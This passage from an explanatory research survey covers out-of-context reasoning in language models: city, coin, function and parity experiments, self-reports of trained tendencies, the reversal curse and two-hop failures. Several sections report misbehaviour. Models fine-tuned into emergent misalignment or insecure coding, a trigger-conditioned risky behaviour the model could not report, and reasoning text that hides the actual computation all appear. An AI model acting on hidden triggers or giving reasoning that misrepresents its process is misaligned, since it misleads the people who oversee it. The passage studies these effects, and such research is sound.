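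2. If not, follow z to the last point from which it could still become a sentence in L. The next letter of z is possible there in L′ but not in L, so the mark is again lower for L.

Either way, a sentence of L will eventually appear with a trace that doesn't fit L′. The learner can always guess the first language on its list that fits all the strings and traces seen so far, without needing tell-tale sets.

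Two marks are enough for any collection of infinite regular languages. An automaton for an infinite language contains a loop, and unrolling the loop gives as many states as needed. Charikar and colleagues reserve one of these states for each earlier language on the list that contains the current one, and mark it so that some trace differs between the two languages.

The most obvious trace with two marks shows only whether each beginning of a sentence is itself a sentence. It works for the languages that contain all but finitely many strings, even though no fixed number of guesses can cover them. Each string missing from such a language is the beginning of a longer sentence, so the trace marks it as a non-sentence. But the trace fails for a collection that contains the language of all strings of 0s and 1s and, for each number i, the language of all strings that don't start with i ones. In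 each of these languages, every beginning of a sentence is also a sentence, so the marks never vary and the teacher can use Gold's strategy again.

Errors in the traces increase the number of marks needed. If each trace may contain up to e wrong marks and the learner knows e, then on the order of k^(2e+1) marks are enough for infinite languages. With two letters and at most one error per trace, the construction uses 64 marks.

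### Traces designed to help

*Globally Consistent Coloring Schemes for Language Identification* (2026), by the same three researchers, reduces the trace to a single bit, or colour, at the end of each string. This is enough to identify the language in every countable collection of infinite languages. The simplest scheme goes through all pairs of candidate languages in which one contains the other. For each pair, it picks a string from the smaller language that no earlier pair has used, and colours it red in the smaller language and blue in the larger. All other strings are blue.

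In the family of squares, for example, the number 16 might be red if the hidden language is the set of squares and blue if it is the set of all positive numbers. A red 16 then rules out the set of all positive numbers. Somebody who knew all the candidates set up this colour code in advance, and it has nothing to do with what makes 16 a square.

The rule with k + 1 marks is less contrived, since it depends only on the language. Charikar and colleagues prove that one-bit schemes with this property also exist, but their proof relies on the axiom of choice. No explicit rule (technically, no Borel map) can do the same with any finite number of colours at the ends of strings.

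All these theorems assume that the traces are well chosen and that the learner knows what they would look like for each candidate. If every string had the same trace, the learner would be back in Gold's original setting. Commented code and step-by-step solutions are part of the motivation for this work, but the theorems don't cover arbitrary comments or reasoning text. A programmer's comment may be true and useful to colleagues but still fit a wrong candidate as well as the right one.

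Experiments also suggest that models' written reasoning doesn't always record the steps they use. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), researchers trained models on artificial school-arithmetic problems, each paired with the written reasoning for a different problem. The models wrote reasoning that belonged to other problems but still solved nearly all problems with up to four operations, and 82–96% of those with five to seven. They must have worked out these answers in a way that the written steps don't show. Accuracy fell to 30% at eleven operations and 20% at fifteen, so reasoning that matches the problem probably matters more in longer calculations.

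## What have language models inferred from scattered training examples?

The experiments in *Connecting the Dots* date from 2024 and used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. But later researchers have borrowed their design, and the tasks are simple enough to compare with the theorems one by one.

Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned finished chat models, which means they trained them further on new documents. In most tasks, each document contains a single observation, such as one distance or one coin flip. The latent has a meaningless name like "City 50337" or "rkadzu", which links the documents without revealing what it refers to. After training, the researchers tested the models for out-of-context reasoning with questions of a different form. With one exception, training included no examples of the test questions.

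A correct answer could be luck, because a model that correctly answers "x + 14" when asked what "rkadzu" computes might give the same answer for any strange name. The researchers asked the same question about the other names and counted how often x + 14 came up. If a model had learned the list of 19 functions but not which name belongs to which function, it would give the right answer 1 time in 19, and it would score no better with the correct name than with the others. For multiple-choice questions about cities, the researchers instead compared the trained model with the untrained one.

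### Five hidden cities

Each model in the city task had to learn five places at once: Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. Each place had 5,045 documents. For each of 500 known cities, five documents gave the distance to the hidden place in different wordings, and five gave the compass direction. The other 45 documents compared the hidden places with one another. The researchers added a random error of up to 200 km to every distance and rounded the result to the nearest 100 km.

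The 56% success rate at naming the city is an average over these five places and ten GPT-3.5 models, each trained with new code names. The models also did well on multiple-choice questions with difficult alternatives, such as Marseille, Lyon, Toulouse and Nice when the answer was Paris.

Three exact distances are enough to locate a place, and the learner had 500 noisy ones. Fitting a position directly to that many distances would, by a rough calculation, locate the city to within about 10 km. The models' average error on new distances was far larger, at 283 km, so they used only a small part of the information in the documents.

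The models also had some help from the prompts, which all said that a company gives code numbers to cities around the world, so the models didn't have to discover that the latent was a real city. The five cities are also all famous. GPT-3.5 could distinguish Paris from London, which are about 340 km apart. But when the hidden city was Ankara, it answered Istanbul, about 350 km away, even when the documents included distances to nearby Turkish cities. Treutlein and colleagues attributed this to a strong preference for well-known cities, so they hid only well-known ones. Enough data should outweigh any preference that doesn't exclude Ankara altogether, so the failure seems to come from how the model learned rather than from the evidence.

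### Four coins

In the coin task, every model learned about four coins. Two were fair, one favoured heads and one favoured tails. The favoured side came up 70% of the time in half the runs and 80% in the other half. Each coin had 1,500 documents with one flip each, and training went through them four times. An ideal learner with 1,500 random flips would confuse a 70% coin with an 80% coin about three times in a million.

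When the researchers asked whether a coin had landed heads 70 or 80 times out of 100, every model leaned towards 80, but those trained on 80% coins leaned further. Using the probabilities of the two answers, the researchers could tell which coin a model had seen in 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 runs and all eight GPT-4 runs. The models had therefore learned something about the strength of the bias, though one trained on the 70% coin would still usually give the wrong answer.

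Part of the trouble may have started in training, where the models learned to exaggerate the coins' biases. When a coin landed on its favoured side 70% of the time, they predicted that side about 82% of the time on average. When it landed there 80% of the time, they predicted it about 97% of the time. Treutlein and colleagues rescored the answers against these exaggerated values, but the results were inconclusive.

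Questions about the direction of a coin's bias were easier than questions about whether it was biased. GPT-3.5 did better than the baseline at choosing which coin to flip to get heads and at placing a sensible bet, but it couldn't tell a biased coin from a fair one. GPT-4 did well on both types of question.

### Functions with and without names

In the function task, a model learned 19 functions of whole numbers between −99 and 98, such as x + 14, x/3 rounded down, and the remainder after division by two. About half of the 96,000 documents gave a single input and output, which means each pair appeared about 13 times. Two points determine a line, so the sample was again far larger than necessary. A lookup table could have predicted every output, so only questions of another form can show whether the model had learned more than a table.

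GPT-3.5 could write a correct Python definition for most of the simple functions. It could also work out an input from an output, although it had only seen outputs computed from inputs in training. In separate runs, it correctly defined functions with large constants, such as x + 883, which are probably uncommon in its earlier training data.

The models defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but showed no sign of being able to define x + 5, often answering x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead. The researchers don't know why. The models also struggled with functions that both multiply and add, such as 3x + 2, even though these are no harder than x + 5 for a learner that fits lines.

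Combining functions was harder still. The task was too difficult without training on examples of it, so this time the researchers provided some. For eight of the functions, they included documents that apply one function to the result of another, or add two results. They then tested the models on the functions that had appeared only in plain input–output pairs. The models beat the baseline by 6% when applying one function after another, and by 20% when adding or subtracting results.

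A model can attach what it learns to a name, so Treutlein and colleagues also tried a task without names. They picked two functions from a set of five (x + 5, x − 1, 3x, x/2 rounded down, and the remainder after division by two). For each document, they chose one of the two at random and showed three inputs with their outputs. As with flipping each coin from a drawer three times, keeping the three pairs together shows which outputs belong to the same function. There were 6,000 documents, far more than the eight needed for a 99% chance of seeing both functions.

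In this task, models reproduced the outputs almost perfectly but did poorly at identifying the two functions. They could, however, often give the number of functions and the largest or smallest possible output for a given input.

### Eight hidden bits

In the parity task, eight variables with random names have hidden values, four of them 1 and four of them 0. Each of the 32,000 training documents gives the parity of a sum of four, five or six of these variables. When asked for the value of a single variable, GPT-3.5 gave the correct value a probability of 80% on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The models could also use the values in other code, for example to predict which of two words a program would print.

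Here identifiability depends on the sums of five variables. Swapping every 0 and 1 would change the parity of those sums but not of the sums of four or six. Without the sums of five, two opposite answers would fit the documents equally well, no matter how many documents there were.

The latent was also less scattered than it looks, because the researchers allowed a variable to occur more than once in a sum, and two copies of the same variable cancel out. For instance, A + B + A + B + C has the same parity as C. If the three lengths were equally common, about 6% of the documents, or some 1,900, reduce to the value of a single variable. A model still has to apply the rule that pairs cancel, but it can get the variable's value from one such document without combining it with others.

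Parity over many bits is hard to learn when the data are noisy or the learner sees only averages. *Connecting the Dots* describes parity as a hard learning problem, but its version has only eight bits and no noise. Even a learner that sees only averages could test all 256 candidates, so success on this task is not evidence that a model could infer a hundred bits.

### The five tasks against the theory

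| Task | Do the data determine the latent? | Examples given | Examples needed | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | Yes | 500 noisy distances | 3 exact distances | Right city 56% of the time |
| Coin | Yes | 1,500 flips | 122 to tell 70% from 80% with 90% confidence | 22 of 24 runs separable |
| Function | Yes, within a class such as ax + b | Each input about 13 times | 2 for a line | Correct code for most simple functions |
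| Mixture | Yes | 6,000 groups of three | About 8 | Poor, but above baseline |
| Parity | Yes, because of the sums of five | 32,000 sums | Fewer than 20 | 80% on the right value |

The computation is easy in every row. The longest, elimination with eight unknowns, takes a few hundred steps. A program written for any of these tasks would make almost no mistakes, so none of the three obstacles from learning theory can explain the models' errors.

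The successes show only that ordinary training can lead a model to infer a latent when the problem is easy and the evidence plentiful. Treutlein and colleagues didn't try to find the smallest number of examples needed, so their experiments don't measure the models' sample complexity.

### The same documents in the prompt

The researchers also tested in-context learning by giving GPT-3.5, without fine-tuning, up to 200 of the documents in its prompt, followed by a test question. On average across all the test questions, in-context learning did worse than fine-tuning on every task. It essentially failed on cities, coins and parity, where going from 10 documents to 200 brought little or no improvement.

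The model had enough data when it failed these tests. Two hundred flips are enough to distinguish the two coins with 95% confidence, and 200 parity sums are ten times as many as an ideal learner needs. But none of the in-context tests allowed a chain of thought before the answer, in which the model could have averaged the flips or eliminated variables step by step.

Treutlein and colleagues conclude that a fine-tuned model probably forms some representation of the latent during training. The alternative is that it memorises its documents, recalls them when it sees a question, and works out the latent then. This seems unlikely if a model can't find the latent even with the documents in its prompt. The argument is plausible, but the comparison isn't equal, since fine-tuning used up to 32,000 relevant documents and the prompt held at most 200.

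The result also does not show that training is generally the better way to make a model infer something. The researchers chose the tasks to demonstrate out-of-context reasoning and did not try to improve the in-context results. In their preliminary tests, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 when both had documents in the prompt. GPT-4o, a later model, also did better than GPT-3.5 on the free-form city questions, but worse than the fine-tuned models.

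### Larger models and open models

GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both models; they left out the function task because of its cost. On the city task, GPT-4 also predicted distances more accurately, with an error of about 180 km compared with 280 km for GPT-3.5. On coins, mixtures and parity, GPT-4 was no better at the training task itself but still answered the other questions better. The larger model therefore seems to have made better use of what both had learned equally well.

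That suggests the ability grows with scale, but the evidence comes from only two models. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how they differ or how its fine-tuning service works, and the researchers ran fewer tests on GPT-4. The researchers also repeated the parity task with 384,000 documents on two sizes of Llama 3, whose weights are public. Both sizes beat the baseline. The 8-billion-parameter model was better at stating the hidden values, while the 70-billion-parameter model was better at using them in other code.

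In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated the city and function tasks on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. They kept the model's original weights fixed and trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. With adapters in every layer, the model showed almost no out-of-context reasoning on either task. With an adapter in a single, well-chosen layer, it described the function 3x + 2 with high accuracy and identified Tokyo with some success. The best layer was the second for the function and the fifteenth for Tokyo.

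Wang and colleagues suspect that the larger set of adapters fitted the training documents too closely. The latent, the documents and the base model were the same in both cases, so whether the model could describe what it had learned depended only on which weights were trained. A failure in one set-up is therefore weak evidence that a model can't infer something.

### Tendencies that no document names

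The latent can also be a habit of the model itself. *Tell me about yourself*, by Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), tested whether models can describe tendencies they acquired in training but never read about. In the main example, as co-author Evans describes it, the researchers trained a model to take risky options in financial decisions, using documents that never mention risk. The model then described itself as "risk-loving". *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) classifies both this and the City 50337 example as inductive out-of-context reasoning.

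*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated three of Betley's tests on open models and measured the share of answers that correctly described the trained behaviour.

| Trained behaviour | Model | Adapter in one layer | Adapters in all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking risky options | Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 85% | 82% |
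| Getting a user to say "ring" | Gemma 2 27B | 66% | 72% |
| Getting a user to say "spring" | Gemma 2 27B | 56% | 68% |

The single-layer adapters were the smallest possible, so the models needed very little new capacity. The last two behaviours come from a game in which the model tries to get its partner to say a secret word without saying it itself. The researchers then asked the model, for example, which word it wanted the user to say, or which film title contained that word.

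A further experiment by Bozoukov and colleagues provides an approximate baseline for these scores. They applied the internal change produced by training on risky choices to a model that answered questions about its code. Only about 22% of the answers then described the code as insecure, so the high scores don't come from a general tendency of the models to say bad things about themselves.

A preference for risk is less clearly identifiable than a coin or a city. If the risky option always offers the larger prize, a love of risk and a love of large prizes explain the choices equally well. A model that calls itself "risk-loving" is using one of several descriptions that fit the examples, perhaps the one people use most often.

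Researchers also disagree about what such answers show. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model can give them only if it has privileged access to its own internal states. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) allow for a simpler explanation, that training a model to take risks may also happen to train it to call itself a risk-taker, without it having to examine itself.

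Their own experiment makes such a coincidence less likely because the hidden structure consists of numbers. The researchers invented 100 buyers and gave each one a type of purchase. One buyer, called Macbeth, always chose between two flats that differed in five respects, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers gave each respect a random weight between −100 and 100, and Macbeth took the flat with the higher weighted total. They trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each buyer. The weights never appeared in the training documents and couldn't be guessed from common sense, because a buyer was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

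The researchers first had the models make new choices for each buyer and used those choices to estimate the weights the models were using. The estimates correlated closely with the true weights, at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate prompts, the researchers then asked the models to report how heavily they weighed each attribute.

| Correlation between reported weights and weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
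|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights, so they were informative but imprecise. For the last row, the researchers showed the models the true weights of half the buyers and tested them on the other half. This gave the models no new information about the buyers in the test, but they reported those buyers' weights more accurately, so part of the earlier error must have come from reporting the weights rather than inferring them.

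This task is harder than the 2024 tasks in two ways. Doubling all of a buyer's weights changes none of the choices, so the examples determine only the weights' relative sizes, and even an ideal learner couldn't recover the actual numbers. Fifty choices are also few for estimating the four remaining ratios. However, the model's reports may not be about itself. They could equally be facts it has inferred about Macbeth, as it might infer the location of City 50337. Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspect.

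A model's description of itself can also change when its tendencies change. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as wrong answers to trivia questions, makes a model harmful more generally. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models first on data that cause emergent misalignment and then on data that reverse it. With no examples of their behaviour in the prompt, the misaligned models rated themselves as significantly more harmful than the original and realigned models rated themselves.

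*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about training models to improve such reports. The tuned models predicted their own behaviour far better than the originals did, but the tuning also changed that behaviour. One tuned Llama model's predictions partly described its behaviour before tuning. On one test, self-reports became more accurate after fine-tuning, but so did a prediction based only on the average behaviour of other models, because the tuned model had become more typical. Only the gain in self-report accuracy beyond the gain in that baseline prediction can count as self-knowledge.

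### Maps of places that don't exist

Most of the latents so far are concepts the models already had. GPT-3.5 had been trained on text about Paris, division by three and biased coins before the experiments, so its task was to connect a new name to a familiar concept. Wang and colleagues think this is why a small change to the model can be enough. Building a latent that matches no existing concept in the model is a different task.

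Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, tested this with an invented city. They scattered 1,024 places over a 100 by 100 km square and wrote sentences giving the distance and bearing between pairs of places. They continued pretraining Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, on these sentences, then asked it about pairs that hadn't appeared.

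| Share of pairs in training | Average error in distance | Average error in bearing |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.11% | 0.79% |
| 60% | 0.85% | 3.67% |
| 40% | 2.63% | 5.36% |

A distance and a bearing fix one place relative to another. As in the rank-one tables, the data therefore determine the whole layout once the sentences link all the places into one network, which takes only 1,023 sentences. If the researchers drew on all 523,776 possible pairs, even the smallest training set was about 200 times larger than necessary. The drop in accuracy from 80% to 40% suggests how much more evidence the model needs than an ideal learner.

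Xia and colleagues also trained a second network to recover the places' coordinates from the model's internal activity. Its average error was about 1.2 km when the model had trained on 80% of the pairs. The sentences don't determine absolute coordinates, since moving the whole city ten kilometres east would leave every sentence true. The researchers supplied the missing reference point by training the second network on the true coordinates of 90% of the places.

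To test whether the model could use its map for another task, the researchers then trained it on descriptions of shortest routes that left out 200 places. The model never found the exact shortest route between two of these places, but its routes started only about 5 km from the right point and led in nearly the right direction. A model that had skipped the first stage of training started about 49 km away, and its direction was close to random. The model's map therefore carried over to a new type of question, though imprecisely. The researchers tested only predictions and internal activity, not whether the model could describe the city in words.

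Whether a latent carries over can depend on the type of evidence. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small transformers from scratch on geometric questions about 5,075 real cities. The questions identified each city by a code number and gave no coordinates. The seven types of question included the distance between two cities, the angle formed by three, and whether two line segments cross. A model trained on all seven formed an internal map of the world.

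Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the model on 100,000 examples that included them, all of a single question type. After training on angles, the model could use the new cities to a significant degree in all the other types of question, but after training on distances, it could use them only for distances. Adding distance examples to another type gave worse results than training on that other type alone. It also made the errors in the new cities' positions on the model's internal map nearly ten times as large.

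Distances to many known cities determine where a new one lies, so the data contained enough information to place the new cities. Their mid-ocean location didn't cause the failure either, since a model trained on them from the start placed them as accurately as any other city. Park doesn't claim to know the cause, and these are small models in an artificial setting. GPT-3.5 did identify City 50337 as Paris from documents giving its distances to other cities, but those documents were mixed with compass directions, and GPT-3.5 had already learned where Paris was.

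## Why does training join some facts and not others?

Many settings of a network's weights can fit the same training documents, but they may produce different answers to a question the documents leave open. A model's inferences therefore depend partly on which setting gradient descent reaches. Researchers call gradient descent's tendency to reach some settings rather than others implicit bias.

### One function stored in two ways

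Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, studied a very small network in which this tendency decides whether the model infers a missing fact. The training data give everyone's city but only some people's language. Every Parisian whose language is given speaks French. Raul lives in Paris, but his language is missing.

The network is a transformer with one attention layer. A value matrix turns each word of the question into a list of numbers, and an output matrix turns those numbers into a score for each possible answer. The two matrices affect the scores only through their product, so theorists often merge them into one to simplify the analysis. If the separate matrices are large enough, the merged and separate versions can express the same functions.

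The researchers trained both versions on 20 city-language pairs, with four people for each pair. The training data included both facts for one of the four people and only the city for the other three. Both versions learned all the training facts. The version with separate matrices also inferred the missing languages, but the merged version never did.

The merged matrix has its own weight for every combination of a person and an answer. Raul never appears in training with a question about language, so nothing separates his weight for French from his weight for Japanese, and all the languages get the same score. With separate matrices, everyone's facts pass through the same output matrix, so whatever the network uses to get from a Parisian to "French" is available for Raul too.

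### Why the smallest weights fill the gap

That explains how the network could infer Raul's language, but not why it does. Separate matrices could also store his city without changing what the network predicts about his language.

The reason is that training keeps changing the weights even after the model gets every training answer right. Doubling the model's scores doubles each right answer's lead over the wrong ones, which lowers the loss further. The weights therefore keep growing, and only their proportions settle. Huang and colleagues prove that, if the attention stays fixed, these proportions are tied to the problem of giving every right answer a lead of at least 1 with the smallest possible weights.

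"Smallest" refers to the sum of the squares of whichever weights gradient descent adjusts. For a merged matrix W, this is the square of the Frobenius norm, which is the root of the sum of its squared entries. For separate matrices W_O and W_V, it is the sum over both of them. The smallest such sum that produces a given W is twice W's nuclear norm:

‖W‖∗ = min ½(‖W_O‖² + ‖W_V‖²), where W_O W_Vᵀ = W.

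Minimising this norm is also how Candès and Recht filled in low-rank tables, and it does much the same here. Suppose Ana has both facts and Raul has only the city, and hold the three stated entries at 1:

| | Ana | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 |
| French | 1 | x |

The sum of squares is 3 + x², so the merged matrix ends up with x = 0. The square of the nuclear norm is

3 + x² + 2|1 − x|,

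which is smallest at x = 1. Filling the gap turns the table into a single repeated pattern, and that takes smaller matrices than making an exception for Raul.

Now let p people have both facts and q people only the city. The square of the nuclear norm becomes

2p + q + qx² + 2√(pq) · |1 − x|,

and its minimum is at x = √(p/q), or at 1 if p is larger than q. Huang and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for the full problem with many cities and languages. Write m_train for the number of people per pair with both facts and m_test for the number with only the city. The right language then leads every wrong answer by at least

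min(1, √(m_train / m_test)).

In the experiment, the lead is about 0.58 with one person against three, and 0.1 with one against a hundred. It depends only on the ratio, not the number of people. Because the weights keep growing, long enough training can turn even a small lead into a confident answer. For the merged matrix, the lead over other languages is exactly zero at any ratio.

With separate matrices, the theorem guarantees only that training approaches a point that satisfies the usual conditions for a minimum, which might not be the minimum itself. Huang and colleagues also show that when the attention is trainable, the merged version can do no better than guess among the languages, at least from a symmetric starting point. They leave the corresponding question for separate matrices open. The result also may not carry over to real language models, which have many layers. But it does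 show that two networks able to represent the same answers can differ completely in what they infer because their weights are arranged differently.

### Inferences from accidental pairings

The calculation doesn't depend on people in Paris having a reason to speak French. If the few Parisians whose programming language is stated all happen to code in Java, the same calculation predicts that Raul does too.

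Huang and colleagues tested this on five open language models with seven to nine billion parameters. For each type of pairing, they made up people and assigned each to one of five pairs of facts. The training data included the first fact for everyone but the second for only 20%. They then tested the models on the second fact for everyone else, ranking ten candidate answers by probability, with the top rank counted as 0. If a model ranked the five possible languages first but in random order, the correct one would have an average rank of 2.

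| Model | City and its real language | City and a wrong language | Country and programming language | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

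The models were almost perfect on real languages, where earlier training helped. On the invented pairings, 17 of the 20 scores were better than 2, some only barely. Qwen apparently learned nothing usable about two of the pairings. A model could learn an association from as few as four people with both facts.

Huang and colleagues call the inferences from invented pairings hallucinations, which seems slightly harsh. If all four Parisians whose programming language you know use Java, Java is a sensible guess for the fifth, and only knowledge from outside the data shows that the pattern is an accident. It is more worrying that, in the theorem, a single person with both facts is enough to put the associated answer ahead, since no finite-sample bound would justify much confidence from one example. The mechanism that completes true patterns also completes accidental ones, because it has no separate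 test for whether a pattern is real.

### Selecting a concept the model already has

The small network had to learn the link between Paris and French from its training data, but Gemma 3 12B had already learned what Tokyo and 3x + 2 were.

Wang and colleagues examined what a single-layer adapter adds to the model's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. For each of three tasks, they compared 40 of these additions, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all lay along one line. The adapter had thus learned simply to push the activations in a fixed direction. Researchers call a direction added this way a steering vector.

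Wang and colleagues took this direction from the adapter and added it on its own. This reproduced much of the out-of-context reasoning on the function 3x + 2, though less reliably than the adapter did. They also trained steering vectors from scratch, which did at least as well as the adapters on risky choices, functions and cities. For functions and cities, they added the vector only where the code name appeared.

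This fits their explanation that training only has to find a direction that activates a concept the model already has. Other parts of the model use that concept for many purposes, so the model can answer questions unlike those in the training documents. In a model trained on safe choices, the words closest to the adapter's direction include "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages. These support the explanation, although the list also includes "clarinet", which does not.

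Other evidence fits less neatly with the idea that training selects an existing concept. For functions and cities, the words nearest to the learned vectors made no sense. Subtracting the activations for a code name from those for the real city or function also gives a steering vector that works in early layers. But the learned vectors point in very different directions from this one, and they also differ between training runs. If training does select an existing concept, there must be many ways of selecting it.

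The explanation also covers only some cases. In one task, Wang and colleagues trained the model to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. A steering vector produced this conditional behaviour almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind, but neither the vector nor an adapter let the model report that it had such a trigger. Both did worse on that test than the untrained model. The study's four tasks all used one model and did not include the biased coins, the mixture of functions or the hidden bits from *Connecting the Dots*. Selecting an existing concept also cannot explain how a model learned the map of an invented city.

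### Facts that work in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that models that learn a fact in one direction, such as that Alice's husband is Bob, fail to infer the reverse, that Bob's wife is Alice. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented people, such as that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time", and worded each fact in 30 different ways. Some facts always had the name before the description, and others always had the description first.

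| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When a fact was tested in reverse, the right name was no more probable than a random name from the data. Larger models, more data and training on additional facts in both orders didn't help. But a model can easily reverse a fact that is in its prompt, so the problem is in how training stores the fact.

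Berglund and colleagues saw a similar pattern with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parents it had named, it could identify the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training data, and the model may have learned to avoid questions about private individuals.

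A model is sometimes right not to reverse a sentence, since "John is tall" doesn't mean that whoever is tall is John. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines the test using a relation and its inverse, such as "husband of" and "wife of", instead of just swapping the two names.

In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) explain the failure for a one-layer transformer. The weight from Alice to Bob determines how strongly "Alice" in the question favours "Bob" as the answer, and the weight from Bob to Alice is stored separately. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" raises the first weight but does not change the second. They prove that the probability of the trained answer approaches 1, while the probability of the reversed answer stays at or below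 1/M, where M is the number of words in the model's vocabulary. This holds even if the training data contain many other couples in both orders. A 24-layer transformer trained on 140 couples in both orders and 60 in one order also stayed at chance on the reverse order of those 60.

Their one-layer model has a merged matrix, so one might hope that separate matrices would help, as they did with Raul. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, prove that they don't. With only "Alice's husband is Bob" in the data, the part of the table that concerns this couple has a single stated entry:

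| Answer | Question about Alice | Question about Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | | |
| Bob | 1 | |

The nuclear norm is already at its minimum when the other three entries are zero. No second person has both facts, so there is no pattern to complete.

Ma and colleagues then add sentences that seem to say nothing, such as "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". They call these an identity bridge. The table now has three stated entries:

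| Answer | Question about Alice | Question about Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | x |
| Bob | 1 | 1 |

This is the same pattern as Ana's and Raul's, and minimising the nuclear norm again makes x positive. The proof assumes that the model represents "wife of" as the exact opposite of "husband of", an idealisation of what researchers have observed in trained models.

In practice, the remedy is unreliable. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 100 invented couples. The model got no reversals right without a bridge and about half right with one. The plain wording "The name of Alice is Alice" never worked. The bridge had to be worded "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", and each forward fact had to be repeated six times. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were single-token numbers, and about 10% when they were three tokens long. Models also learned a false shortcut, answering that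 the wife of Bob is Bob.

In the wording that worked, "Alice" is the answer to a question about a wife. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) suggests why this may matter. The researchers tested two training methods that hide words and have the model fill them in, sometimes using the words after the gap. Both methods produced correct reversals where the accuracy of ordinary next-word training stayed near zero. On invented celebrities, for example, they reached 86% and 45%. But when the researchers never hid the name that the reverse question would ask for, accuracy fell to 0% on all three data sets where they could run this test.

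Tests for a shared internal representation of a fact and its reverse also found little sign of one. Depending on the method, the representations of the two were about as far apart as those of unrelated facts, or of different facts about the same person. The models seem to have learned the reverse as a second fact instead of deriving it from the first, although the tests could have missed a nonlinear connection.

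### Why a function can run backwards

In *Connecting the Dots*, GPT-3.5 could work out a function's input from its output. The difference probably comes from what the model has to retrieve.

Suppose "rkadzu" stands for x + 14, and someone asks which input gives 21. The question contains the code name, as the training documents did, so the model can go from the name to the concept, the direction it was trained in. It can already undo addition by subtracting, so it can compute 21 − 14 = 7 without having seen this pair. All the training pairs support the same concept, so one link from the name to the concept is enough for every input and output.

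No rule connects the two members of a couple such as Bob and Alice, so knowing 99 couples gives no information about the hundredth. When the question mentions only Bob, the model has to produce "Alice", but training never strengthened a link that ends in "Alice".

If this explanation is right, functions should lose their advantage when the answer has to be the code name. A model trained only on documents where "rkadzu" comes first should struggle to name the function that turns 7 into 21, unless the question lists the options. The steering vector results fit this explanation, since adding a vector at the code name was enough for Gemma to describe the function. But that doesn't show whether Gemma could recall the code name from a description of the function, so the explanation remains a plausible inference.

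### Two facts learned apart

A different failure occurs when a conclusion needs two facts in succession. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught models made-up facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing" in separate documents, then asked where Russ's spouse was born. For 450 of the 693 such chains, training also included the two-step question and its answer so that the models could learn the task. The other 243 were used for testing.

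Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the individual facts. They could usually combine them when they wrote out the intermediate step, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. The two open models, whose output probabilities could be measured, gave the right city about the same probability as a random one. The globality barrier doesn't explain this failure, because it concerns information spread over a long input, and the question here is short.

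Zhu and colleagues prove a similar result for their one-layer model. Training on A → B and B → C raises the probability of both facts to nearly 1 but leaves the probability of C given A at or below 1/M.

Larger models have many layers, so they could in principle look up Hay in an early layer and Showing in a later one. This works only if the first fact is stored in an earlier layer than the second. If facts landed in layers at random, the order would be right about half the time, so wrong ordering alone couldn't push accuracy down to chance. Balesni and colleagues forced the right order in Llama by training the first facts in the early layers and the second facts in later ones, but this didn't help. They also tried an extra training signal that rewarded the model for representing Hay internally while reading the question, which didn't help either.

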